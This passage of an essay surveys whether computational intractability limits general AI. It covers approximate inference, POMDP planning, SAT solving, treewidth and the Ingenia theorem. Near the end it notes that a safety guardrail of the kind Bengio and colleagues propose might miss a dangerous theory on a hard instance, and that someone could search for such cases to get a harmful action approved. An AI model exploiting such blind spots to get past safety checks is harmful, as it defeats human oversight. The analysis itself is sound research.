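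A guarantee of small additive error may also be inadequate. In the chemical process example, the true chance of an accident was 1.08 per cent, and a guardrail that missed the dangerous theory put it at 0.18 per cent. A guarantee of one percentage point allows that mistake. When the danger is small, the guardrail needs a relative guarantee, but providing one is NP-hard even without evidence, because a relative estimate has to distinguish zero from every positive probability. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* examines several weaker versions of exact counting and concludes that only one class provably makes the problem simpler, which is estimates that meet a relative error bound with high probability. Computing these is still NP-hard, for the same reason.

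In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997), Dagum and Luby later gave a fast randomised algorithm for an important exception, networks without extreme conditional probabilities. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability across all settings of the variable's parents. The largest ratio of highest to lowest in the network is the *local variance bound*, *B*. If a delay is 40 per cent likely in rain and 20 per cent likely in dry weather, the ratio for "delay" is 2. A clause variable has an unlimited ratio because its parents completely determine its value. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, concludes that determinism makes inference hard, since variables that are nearly certain given their parents can encode a formula.

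The algorithm is a variant of *likelihood weighting*. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values and weights each run by how probable those values were in that run, so it does not need to discard runs that disagree with the evidence. With *k* observations, the weights of two runs differ by at most a factor of *B*^*k*. If *B* is 2, that factor is 8 for three observations and about a billion for thirty. Kwisthout reports that if the number of observations is unlimited, inference remains NP-hard for every *B* greater than 1 and any additive error below 1/2.

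This limits how much the exception helps a general agent. A robot may have thousands of sensor readings, and its model will probably include some facts that are certain, such as that a parcel can't be in two places at once. Scientist AI is meant to reason about scientific theories, many of which make sharp predictions. Its designers could still get a guarantee for a restricted kind of model, but merely approximating the posterior doesn't provide one.

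### Near-optimal policies for POMDPs

Settling for near-optimal answers also does little to help an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward, even one per cent. This holds even if the agent receives no observations.

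The proof magnifies a small chance of failure by repeating a test. Suppose a formula has ten clauses. In each round, the environment secretly picks one clause at random, and the agent sets the switches without feedback. The agent passes if its setting satisfies the chosen clause, and it gets the reward only if it passes 100 rounds in a row. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can be certain of success by using a satisfying setting every time. If not, every setting breaks at least one clause, so the agent has at most a 90 per cent chance of passing each round and at most about a 0.003 per cent chance of passing all 100. A planner that guaranteed even one per cent of the best reward could therefore be used to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

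Finding a policy at least as good as the average policy is NP-hard for agents that must respond to the same observation in the same way every time. In the POMDPs used for this proof, a policy earns 1 if it encodes an assignment that satisfies a given Boolean formula, and 0 otherwise. If any policy earns 1, the average is above zero, so any policy that does at least as well as the average must also earn 1. For agents that can use their whole history, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the best achievable reward to within a constant factor unless P = PSPACE.

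Even when an agent can see the full state of its environment, finding a policy within any fixed additive error of the best is EXP-hard if the problem is described compactly. It is therefore intractable without any unproved assumption. However, the proof uses rewards too large to write out in a polynomial number of digits, so it doesn't cover rewards on a fixed scale, such as the probability of reaching a goal.

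Lusena and colleagues recommend that developers stop trying to guarantee both speed and quality for all POMDPs. They add that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many instances, and suggest that experiments may be the best way to judge such algorithms. This supports premise 4 only for guarantees that cover every POMDP. An algorithm with no such guarantee might still be reliable on the problems a particular agent meets.

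### Planning by sampling the future

An agent that can see the current state doesn't have to compute a value for every state. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) describes a planner whose running time doesn't depend on the number of states. The planner needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state.

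1. From the current state, the planner simulates each of the *k* actions *C* times.
2. It does the same from each resulting state, and continues to depth *H*.
3. It gives the states at the bottom a value of zero and works back up. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of its *C* sampled results, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
4. It takes the action with the highest value at the top.

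The method works because the planner needs only the average value of what may happen next, and the accuracy of a sampled average depends on the size of the sample, not on the number of possible outcomes. For the same reason, an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

The number of simulated steps grows as (*kC*)^*H*. With *k* = 2 actions and *C* = 10 samples of each, the search takes 20^5, or about 3 million, steps at depth *H* = 5, and 20^10, or about 10^13, at depth 10. A computer that simulates a billion steps a second would need about three milliseconds for the shallower search and nearly three hours for the deeper one.

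The proved guarantee requires far more than 10 samples. Suppose there are two actions, each reward is between 0 and 1, and rewards at each step count for 90 per cent as much as those at the step before, so the total is at most 10. Under the theorem's formula, guaranteeing a policy whose total reward is within 1 of the best requires a depth of about 79 and tens of billions of samples per action at each node. The planner would need more than 10^800 simulated steps to choose one action.

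Better analysis could reduce that number, but some exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that can only query a simulator. Kearns and colleagues imagine a path that forks *H* times, with a reward at just one of the 2^*H* ends. The simulator's output doesn't indicate which end has the reward, so any method must try a large share of them to be reasonably sure of finding it. With 30 forks, there are about a billion ends. This argument doesn't depend on P ≠ NP, but it doesn't apply to a planner that can examine the model itself, as LeCun's does when it follows the slope of the predicted cost.

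Kearns and colleagues also suggest ways to save time. Taking fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to about its square root without adding much error. A planner that already has rough estimates of states' values can search less deeply by using them instead of zeros at the bottom of the tree. The guarantee then depends on a bound on the error of those estimates, and a designer may not have such a bound if the estimates come from a neural network.

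Another option is to choose from a limited set of strategies, such as those that use little memory. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, by the same three researchers, studies how much simulated experience is enough to choose a near-best strategy from such a set, even in a POMDP. They explain in the 2002 paper that the amount of computation needn't depend on the number of states if the set isn't too complex. But the chosen strategy is near-optimal only compared with the others in the set, and all of them may be poor.

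### Close in value and close in content

Approximation guarantees usually concern an answer's value, but an answer with nearly the best value can be quite different from the best answer. Suppose the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms is an infection, at 31 per cent, and the next is a reaction to a drug, at 30 per cent. The second explanation has about 97 per cent of the first one's probability, but a doctor who accepts it will stop the drug instead of treating the infection. An answer can also be close to the best one in content but far below it in value, as when a code with one wrong digit fails to open a safe.

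Closeness in value is enough when the value measures everything the user cares about. If the doctor just wants the best chance of naming the right cause, choosing the second explanation lowers that chance by only one percentage point. Closeness in value isn't enough when the user relies on the content of the answer. A researcher who records the drug reaction as the established cause and draws further conclusions from it may be badly mistaken. Kwisthout (2015) points out that computer scientists normally mean closeness in value when they say an algorithm approximates a problem, and treats what "approximate" should mean for explanations as a crucial question.

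A similar dispute exists in cognitive science, where many researchers model perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference, and critics object that these computations are intractable. A common reply is that the mind only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply doesn't work on its own. Their example is the search for the most probable explanation, the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most likely given the evidence. Finding this combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one with nearly the highest probability, or one whose probability is at least *q*, for any fixed *q* between 0 and 1. Relaxing the goal in either of these ways therefore doesn't make the general problem tractable.

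They accept that approximate algorithms often run fast and perform well, but attribute this to the inputs those algorithms receive. For example, if a model applies only to networks of small treewidth, finding the most probable explanation exactly is tractable. They ask modellers to state such restrictions and prove that they help. The argument is a sound criticism of anyone who assumes that an algorithm is tractable because it is approximate. It doesn't show that minds fail on the inputs they encounter, or how narrow the restrictions have to be.

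Some Bayesian modellers, including Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro, propose that the mind draws a few samples from the posterior instead of calculating probabilities. Even a few samples can be useful. If one of two explanations has a probability of 70 per cent, someone who always chooses it will be right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for someone who acts on a single sample and about 63 per cent for someone who follows the majority of five. Huggins adds that for some distributions, under reasonable assumptions, drawing samples is easy but calculating probabilities is not.

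But sampling can itself be hard. In the network with the coin *Y*, one true sample from the posterior would show whether the formula has a solution, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Practical samplers often start from an arbitrary state and change it step by step until it behaves like a draw from the posterior, and on some networks this takes exponentially many steps. The reply from sampling therefore succeeds only where samplers converge quickly, which is the kind of restriction on inputs that Kwisthout and colleagues ask for.

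Resource-rational theorists, such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, give a different reply. They hold that a mind should make the best use of its limited time and memory, which may mean using shortcuts whose answers are far from the Bayesian ideal. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, says the claim that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality is mistaken on any reasonable understanding of approximation, and describes this view as a retreat. The resource-rational view does give up the claim that the mind's answers are close to ideal, but it also avoids the objection from hardness of approximation, because a mind can use its resources well without guaranteeing near-optimal answers.

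## Whether a general agent meets the hard cases

Premise 3 of the hardness argument is that a general agent meets the hard instances of its search problem. NP-hardness can't establish this, because a problem can be NP-hard whether its hard instances are common or rare. Testing the premise requires evidence about the tasks that occur in the world, as well as theorems.

### Other ways to measure running time

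Let *T*(*x*) be the number of steps an algorithm takes on instance *x*. Theorists summarise *T* in several ways, each with its own assumption about the instances.

| Analysis | What it bounds, for instances of size *n* | What has to be true for the bound to help |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The largest *T*(*x*) | Nothing further |
| Average-case | The expected *T*(*x*) when *x* comes from a chosen distribution | The agent's instances follow that distribution |
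| Smoothed | The largest expected time after small random changes to *x* | Every instance contains some noise |
| Parameterised | The largest *T*(*x*) when some feature of *x* has size *k* | *k* is small |

An average-case bound gives limited reliability. If a planner takes one second on average, at most one instance in a hundred can take 100 seconds or more, provided the instances come from the distribution the theorem assumes. Quicksort, a common sorting method, is usually faster than merge sort but has a worse worst-case bound. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that an attacker can exploit that worst case by sending a server lists that force Quicksort to take about *n*² steps to sort *n* items. Programmers can prevent the attack by having Quicksort make some of its choices at random. This works because every list is easy to sort under most of the random choices, a property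 that not every problem shares.

### A tour of 85,900 places

In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. The computation took about 136 years of processor time. Their program, Concorde, starts with a relaxed problem in which a tour may use fractions of legs. The shortest relaxed tour is easy to find and can't be longer than the shortest real one. Concorde then adds conditions that every real tour meets but the current relaxed tour breaks, and solves the problem again. When this stops helping, it splits the problem into two cases, one in which the tour uses a particular leg and one in which it doesn't. The number of cases can grow exponentially, but on many maps the added conditions eliminate nearly all of them.

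The relaxed problem is a *linear program*, meaning its objective and constraints are linear. Concorde solves it with the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947. The constraints define a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, lowering the objective, until no neighbouring corner is better. In practice, the number of moves is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described distorted cubes on which Dantzig's rule for choosing moves visits every corner, which with 50 variables means about 10^15 corners.

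Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this gap in 2001 by inventing smoothed analysis. They proved that if a small random error is added to each number in any linear program, a version of the simplex method takes an expected number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the program and in 1/σ, where σ is the typical size of the errors. The distorted cubes depend on very precise numbers, so a little noise destroys the long path. An engineer working with measured costs is unlikely to run into such a cube.

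This result gives critics of premise 3 only limited support, because other methods already solve linear programming in polynomial time, even in the worst case. Noise helps with only some NP-hard problems. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking showed in 2004 that knapsack can be solved in polynomial expected time if the parcels' values are slightly random. Their results also imply that noise in the distances doesn't do the same for the travelling salesman problem, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

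An instance's size is also a poor guide to its difficulty. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) let an optimiser propose instances, timed a solver on each one and used the times to guide the next proposals. They found a set of distances between 20 places that took Concorde about 8 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for a standard map of 229 cities. The difficulty depends on the solver, because the Held–Karp method, which dates from 1962, needs about 4 × 10^8 steps for 20 places, or less than half a second at a billion steps a second.

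### Networks that are nearly trees

In parameterised analysis, researchers look for algorithms whose running time is at most *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*, where *k* measures some feature of the instance and *c* is fixed. The exponential growth is then confined to *f*(*k*). For inference in Bayesian networks, *k* is usually the treewidth.

Suppose a road has 1,000 segments in a row, each either delayed or clear, and each segment's chance of delay depends only on the segment before it. There are 2^1000 combinations of delays, but a computer doesn't need to list them. It can use

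*P*(delay here) = *P*(delay here | delay before) × *P*(delay before) + *P*(delay here | clear before) × *P*(clear before)

for one segment after another, which takes about 2,000 multiplications in all. The shortcut works because the state of one segment contains everything the later segments depend on.

For other networks, the computer groups the variables into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters as a tree. Each variable must appear in at least one cluster with all its parents, and the clusters that contain the same variable must be connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster in the arrangement that keeps that cluster as small as possible. With *n* yes-or-no variables and treewidth *w*, inference takes about *n* × 2^(*w*+1) steps.

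If traffic at each junction of a city grid directly affects the neighbouring junctions, a 30 × 30 grid has a treewidth of about 30. Exact inference takes about 2 × 10^12 steps, which is about half an hour at a billion steps a second. At the same speed, a 60 × 60 grid would take more than 250,000 years.

Some useful networks are far from trees. In 1999 Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan studied a medical network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, and reported that exact inference on difficult cases would typically involve clusters of about 150 variables. A network with large treewidth isn't necessarily hard, since its probabilities may allow another shortcut.

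Treewidth also affects how hard logical formulas are to solve. One kind of formula describes a network with a switch on every link, and requires an odd number of switches to be on at some junctions and an even number at the others. If the number of odd junctions is odd, no setting works, because each switch counts at two junctions. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, made such formulas from ladder-shaped networks, which have treewidth 2, and from highly connected ones. Both kinds had nearly the same number of clauses per variable. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose hit a median of 117 dead ends on the ladders and 5,550 on the highly connected networks.

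### Why SAT solvers succeed on industrial formulas

Engineers check circuits and programs by writing a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a certain fault can occur. According to *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025), solvers can often handle practical problems with millions of variables.

A solver sets one switch at a time and works out the consequences. If two of a clause's three parts are false, the third must be true. When a clause breaks, a simple solver reverses its latest choice and continues. Modern solvers also use *clause learning*. Suppose a formula contains the clauses

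(not *p* or not *a* or *b*), (not *p* or not *a* or *c*) and (not *p* or not *b* or not *c*).

The solver turns *p* on, sets 20 unrelated switches and then turns *a* on. Now *b* and *c* must both be on, which breaks the last clause. This shows that *p* and *a* can't both be on, so the solver adds the clause (not *p* or not *a*) and jumps back to the point where it set *p*. It can then turn *a* off at once. Without the new clause, it might repeat the same mistake for each of the about one million settings of the unrelated switches.

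Clause learning helps most when each conflict involves only a few switches. Such conflicts are common in circuits and software, whose parts interact through few connections. But researchers still cannot fully explain why industrial formulas are so easy to solve.

The method also has proven limits. Everything a solver learns this way follows by a simple rule called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution needs exponentially many steps to show that *n* + 1 pigeons don't fit into *n* holes with one pigeon per hole. Fravel and colleagues tested solvers on the formula for 12 pigeons and 11 holes. MiniSat, a standard clause-learning solver, had not solved it after a minute, while a solver that first looked for symmetries took 0.009 seconds.

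In competitions, solvers succeed on a wide range of problems but not all. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) ran five solver configurations on 519 problems in logic and linear arithmetic from a 2026 competition, and only 8 remained unsolved by all five after 20 minutes. In the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition, the winner solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a research group's account of the event. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gives the planned number of problems as 300 to 600, so the winner solved between 46 and 92 per cent. These percentages don't measure how often engineers meet hard formulas, because the competition selects for difficulty. The SAT Competition requires each main-track team to submit 20 new problems, at least half of which must be too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver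 within an hour.

Some useful problems remain difficult. Quantum computer designers want to know the distance of an error-correcting code, which is roughly the smallest number of errors that can go undetected. *SAT, MaxSAT, and SMT for QLDPC Distance Computation* (2026) compared exact methods for calculating this distance under a two-hour limit. Conventional SAT solvers began to run out of time on the hardest codes before the best optimisation methods did. Which problems are too difficult also changes as solvers improve. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes solvers rewritten by AI agents that beat the 2025 competition winners in the developers' own tests.

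### Random formulas near 4.27 clauses per variable

Hard instances can also be common without anyone designing them. In random 3-SAT, a formula consists of *m* clauses chosen at random over *n* variables. Each clause rules out one eighth of the possible settings of the variables, so the average number of satisfying settings is 2^*n* × (7/8)^*m*. This average falls below one when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, and large formulas beyond that point are almost never satisfiable.

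The actual change comes earlier, at about 4.267 clauses per variable (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*). The average number of solutions is misleading because a few formulas have enormous numbers of them. With 200 variables and 854 clauses, the average is about 50 billion, although roughly half the formulas have no solution.

MiniSat's running time peaks near the same ratio. When there are far fewer clauses, most formulas have many solutions and the solver soon finds one, while far more clauses lead it to a contradiction after a few choices. Near the threshold, many partial assignments show no contradiction until most of the variables are set. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers* reports that specially generated random formulas in this critical region are hard even for advanced solvers, at sizes far smaller than many practical problems.

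People may push real timetables towards a boundary similar to the one in random formulas. For example, a delivery firm might keep adding parcels until its vans can barely finish on time, which leaves few workable routes. Whether such a problem is hard depends on its structure as well as on how tight the schedule is. If all the deliveries are along one straight road, planning the route is easy however many parcels there are.

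### Language models on the same formulas

Hazra and colleagues gave language models random formulas with at most 10 variables, some of them presented as a menu that had to suit several diners, and asked them to find a solution or report that none existed. Near the threshold, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and similar models were right only about 10 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did better near the threshold than the others did on easy formulas. Ten true-or-false variables have only 1,024 possible combinations of values, which a computer can check almost instantly, so intractability can't explain mistakes on formulas this small.

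In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested models on pairs of formulas that differed by a small edit, one satisfiable and the other not, and counted a pair as solved only if the model got both right. GPT-5, released in 2025, solved 79 per cent of pairs with 25 variables and 35 per cent with 50, though only about a fifth of the 50-variable runs finished. They also tested 2-SAT, which is in P, and Claude Opus 4 still recognised fewer of the unsatisfiable formulas as the formulas grew.

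Language models may struggle with different problems than solvers do. In Verma's tests, Llama 4 Maverick was right on 53 per cent of the highly connected formulas but only 22 per cent of the ladders, which are much easier for the solver Glucose. Llama 3.3 was right every time on the standard versions of five pigeonhole formulas, but renaming the variables and reordering the clauses, which doesn't affect the logic, reduced its accuracy to about 7 per cent.

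Such results are weak evidence of what newer models can do, and a model doesn't have to do the search itself. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) train models to translate puzzles into formulas and pass them to a solver. The training rewards correct answers and formulas logically equivalent to the original puzzle. Such an agent can still make translation errors, but once it has the right formula, the hard instances that matter are the ones that are hard for the solver.

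### Ciphers and opponents

Cryptographers create hard instances deliberately. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number of the kind used in RSA encryption, using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. Common RSA keys have 617 digits. Someone who has a message and its encrypted form can also write the search for the key as a 3-SAT formula, so a solver that takes any 3-SAT formula as input can be given this one.

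No one has proved that ciphers are hard to break, but the evidence that they are applies to typical keys as well as the worst ones. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai found a problem about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, whose random instances are at least as hard as the worst cases of certain other lattice problems. Those worst cases aren't known to be NP-hard, so his result doesn't show that the random instances are hard if we assume only that P ≠ NP.

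An opponent can also choose ordinary-looking instances that are difficult for a particular program. Fravel and colleagues searched for formulas with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses that were slow for three solvers at once. A typical random formula of that size took the fastest solver about 0.01 seconds, and the slowest from an equally large random search took 0.47 seconds. Their optimiser, using only the running times, found one that took 12 seconds. Another solver finished it in 0.63 seconds, but after adding that solver to the group and searching again, the researchers found formulas that slowed all of them. People have beaten strong game-playing programs in a similar way, by steering them into positions they handle badly.

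The same study suggests that ordinary work rarely produces such formulas. The researchers compared two of their own formulas with 498 competition formulas of similar or smaller size, and 78 per cent were easier than both. All the others came from families that people had designed or generated to be difficult. No formula from an application or a planning task was nearly as hard as either of the two.

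An agent may be able to avoid a hard instance even when an opponent has set it. A commenter on the post *10 quick takes about AGI* predicts that even a superintelligence will fail to break some ciphers, but doubts that this would limit it much, because it could get what it wants without breaking them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives real examples from intelligence agencies, which steal keys, intercept computers in the mail and exploit faulty software. An agent can also change its surroundings to make its problem easier, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor for robots to follow.

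### The argument from human intelligence

People have general intelligence, but their brains have limited computing power and presumably can't quickly solve arbitrary NP-hard problems. So human-like general intelligence can't require solving the hard instances of these problems. *Computation complexity of AGI design* accepts this reasoning, although the post argues that creating a machine with general intelligence may be intractable.

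If a delivery driver can plan a good day's work without finding the shortest route, a machine that matches the driver doesn't need to find it either. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't show how to build such a machine, and whether learning from human data could produce one is a separate dispute. The post suggests that evolution may have succeeded by extraordinary luck, and that we observe its success only because we are among the results. This conjecture is about finding an intelligent program, and is compatible with the program itself needing little computation to run.

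The argument also does not apply to designs whose guarantees go beyond human performance. AIXItl's guarantee compares it with every program within certain limits, and human performance comes with no similar guarantee. A person who checks software for security holes can miss one, so human ability is no evidence that a machine can reliably find them all.

Doing better than people needn't require solving the hard instances either. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that machines would need only better imperfect heuristics than ours to defeat us. Chess programs already play far better than any person, although chess generalized to boards of any size is provably intractable. Human intelligence therefore refutes premise 3 for designs that aim to match people, but the premise may still hold for designs that promise near-optimal answers.

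### The argument from generality

The opposite argument is that a general agent faces the general problem, including its hard instances, because it has to accept whatever task comes next. A navigation program can rely on road maps, and a medical program can rely on the shape of its network, but the designers of a general agent can't assume small treewidth, noisy numbers or any other restriction that makes search easy.

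*Computation complexity of AGI design* compares general intelligence to a magic wand. A machine that solved every problem would be suspiciously like the universal algorithms that mathematicians have repeatedly proved impossible. Part of this argument can be made precise using *pseudorandom generators*, which are short, fast programs that expand a secret random number into a long stream of bits. If secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, no fast program can predict the next bit much better than chance. In that case, no fast agent can predict well in every environment that a short, fast program could produce.

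This is a serious obstacle for anyone who promises near-optimal prediction across all such environments, but it affects weather forecasting only if the weather behaves like the output of a cipher. Anyone arguing from generality must show that the helpful restrictions fail in the world, not just that the agent's formal language can express harder cases. A SAT solver, for example, accepts every formula, but engineers use it mostly on formulas from circuits and programs. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly distinguishes an algorithm for arbitrary instances from a way to solve the particular instance at hand, perhaps by exploiting some regularity in it. A commenter on the magic-wand post adds that AIXItl's brute-force approach makes sense only for an agent that knows nothing about its problems in advance, whereas real problems come with a lot of usable information.

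A general agent could recognise which restrictions hold for each task and choose its method accordingly, as a mathematician does. But recognising them may be difficult. For example, finding the treewidth of an arbitrary network is NP-hard, although there are fast methods for checking whether it is below a small fixed number. And not every real problem meets a restriction that makes it easy, as the quantum codes and the medical network show.

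Premise 3 is probably true of any long-lived agent if it means only that some hard instance will turn up. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 instances a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being hard. The agent then has about a two-thirds chance of meeting at least one within three years. A hard instance might make the delivery robot drive a slightly longer round, but it might make a guardrail like the one Bengio and colleagues propose miss the one theory that predicts a disaster. Someone who wanted to get a harmful action approved could also search for such cases on purpose.

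## The claim that learning a human-like system is intractable

A designer who can't write a good program by hand may have a computer learn one from examples. The search then takes place during training, over programs or, in a neural network, over the *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one node affects another. Some cognitive scientists argue that this search is intractable if the goal is a human-like system. If they are right, the hardness argument counts against machine learning as a route to general intelligence, even for systems that do little searching after training.

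### Training a network with three nodes

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with three nodes is NP-complete. Two nodes read the inputs, and the third combines their outputs. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total is above the node's threshold, and 0 otherwise. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network give the right output for every example on a list.

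Their proof starts from a puzzle like this one. A manager wants to divide the staff between a day shift and a night shift so that no team works entirely on one shift. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete when people can belong to several overlapping teams. To turn the puzzle into a training problem, give the network one input for each person and these examples:

- if nobody is present, the output is 1;
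- if one person is present alone, the output is 0;
- if the people present are exactly the members of one team, the output is 1.

A few more examples force C to output 1 only when A and B both do. Each person, when alone, must then turn off A or B. The manager puts everyone who turns off A on the day shift and everyone else on the night shift. Suppose this put a whole team on the day shift. A is on when nobody is present, so its threshold is negative, and each team member's weight is no higher than that threshold. The sum of their weights is even lower, so A is off when the whole team is present, which contradicts the examples. The same reasoning about B rules out a team that works only nights. Conversely, any valid division of the staff gives suitable weights. A gives each day worker a weight of −1 and each night worker a large positive weight, B does the reverse, and both have a threshold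 of −1/2.

Engineers nonetheless train networks with billions of weights, using *gradient descent*. The computer measures the network's errors on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect those errors, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces them, and repeats. Gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding the best weights.

### Why gradient descent works so often

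Part of the explanation is that engineers don't need the best weights, so premise 1 of the hardness argument is false for most training. They can also use a bigger network. In the staffing puzzle, a single node can recognise a single example if its weights are 1 for each person present in that example and −1 for everyone else, and its threshold is just below the number of people present. A network with one such node for every example whose output should be 1 fits the whole list without any search. Blum and Rivest's problem is hard because it allows only two nodes to read the inputs, and they noted that a more powerful network can be easier to train.

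Since 2018 several research groups have proved that gradient descent fits the training examples almost perfectly if the network is wide enough. The networks in these proofs are usually far wider than real ones. In many of the proofs, the network's internal features also hardly change during training, whereas much of the success of real networks seems to come from the features they learn.

The ability to fit examples also can't explain why networks do well on new cases. The network that recognises each example separately outputs 0 for every new case, so it has learned nothing useful. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted those too. The same networks do well on new photographs when they are trained on correct labels.

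A common explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple patterns before complicated ones, and that real-world data contain many simple patterns. In 2019 Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found that, early in training, a network's improvement came almost entirely from patterns that a linear classifier could also capture. But no one has a general way to tell, before training, whether a data set is simple in a way that suits a particular network.

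Gradient descent fails to learn some very simple rules. For example, a rule might label each setting of 100 switches "odd" or "even" according to how many switches in a secret subset are on. Any two different subsets give the same label on exactly half of all settings. A guess that is wrong about just one switch therefore predicts the labels no better than a completely wrong one, and the learner can't tell when it is close. The forum post *The subset parity learning problem* compares this with a box that is supposed to show whether you are getting warmer or colder but almost always gives a random answer.

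Ordinary algebra solves the same problem in moments, because each labelled setting gives one equation about the subset and slightly more than 100 equations are usually enough. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong at random, the algebra fails too, and nobody knows a fast method. How hard it is to learn a rule depends on the rule, the data and the method.

### AI-by-Learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim a much more general result that covers every method of learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system and has flawless data about human behaviour. They assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists, and ask whether the engineer can find one in a feasible amount of time.

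They call this problem *AI-by-Learning* and define it as follows.

- *D* is a distribution of pairs (*s*, *b*), where *s* is a situation and *b* is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of bits, and *n* is the greatest length of a situation. The engineer can draw random pairs from *D*.
- *K* is the greatest length the engineer's program may have.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones that people might display in situation *s*. For simplicity, *B*ₛ has the same size in every situation, so a random choice is human-like with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|.

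The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than *K*, such that

Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The engineer's method only has to succeed with probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can be tiny, but they must be *non-negligible*, meaning that for large *n* each is at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d*.

This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and people might display 64 of them in any given situation. A random choice is then human-like 6.25 per cent of the time. If situations are *n* = 100 bits long and ε is 1/*n*², a program that is human-like 6.26 per cent of the time passes. The *Ingenia theorem* states that AI-by-Learning is intractable even by this standard.

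### The proof

The proof relies on another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Here each example is a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. The solver can draw random examples, receives a number *k* and knows that one of two things is true:

1. some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts every label correctly;
2. no program of length at most *k*, however slow, is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^*c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

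The problem is to decide which case holds. In the second case, the extra term shrinks faster than 1/*n*^*d* for any fixed *d*, so even the best program does essentially no better than a coin toss.

Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that it is NP-hard to tell whether some short program predicts every label or every short program learns almost nothing. Roughly, he starts from the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest set of keys that opens a complicated lock. Each key is a long table of random bits, and he constructs examples whose labels are encrypted with these keys. A program that contains enough of the right keys can decrypt every label, and any other program learns almost nothing. Hirahara proves that a short program can't contain many keys, because they are long and random. A short program that predicts every label therefore exists only if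 a small set of keys opens the lock.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose a fast method solves AI-by-Learning. Given an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set *K* equal to *k*, and proceed like this:

1. Run the learning method on random examples to get a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat many times and keep the program with the best test result.
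4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

Suppose the method succeeds on one run in 100 and a successful program is right 51 per cent of the time. If a perfect program exists, 500 runs have about a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one successful program, and 200,000 test examples per run are enough to reliably distinguish 51 per cent from 50. If no short program beats chance, every test result is almost certainly close to 50 per cent. The procedure is fast and nearly always right, so it solves an NP-hard problem. That is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms, an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

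### How the authors account for current systems

Machine learning has produced systems that imitate people well enough to fool some of them. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that engineers had limited time to build these systems, so the engineers can't have solved an intractable problem, and the systems must fall short of even the theorem's low standard. They call them "decoys" and say the systems look human-like only because the tests are too easy. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the intractability by modelling language, vision and reasoning separately, because a fast way to build the parts and combine them would also be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

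Their evidence for this is weak. The tests they cite date from 2023 or earlier and found that systems of that time made errors people don't make. This is a much weaker result than finding that the systems matched people no better than chance.

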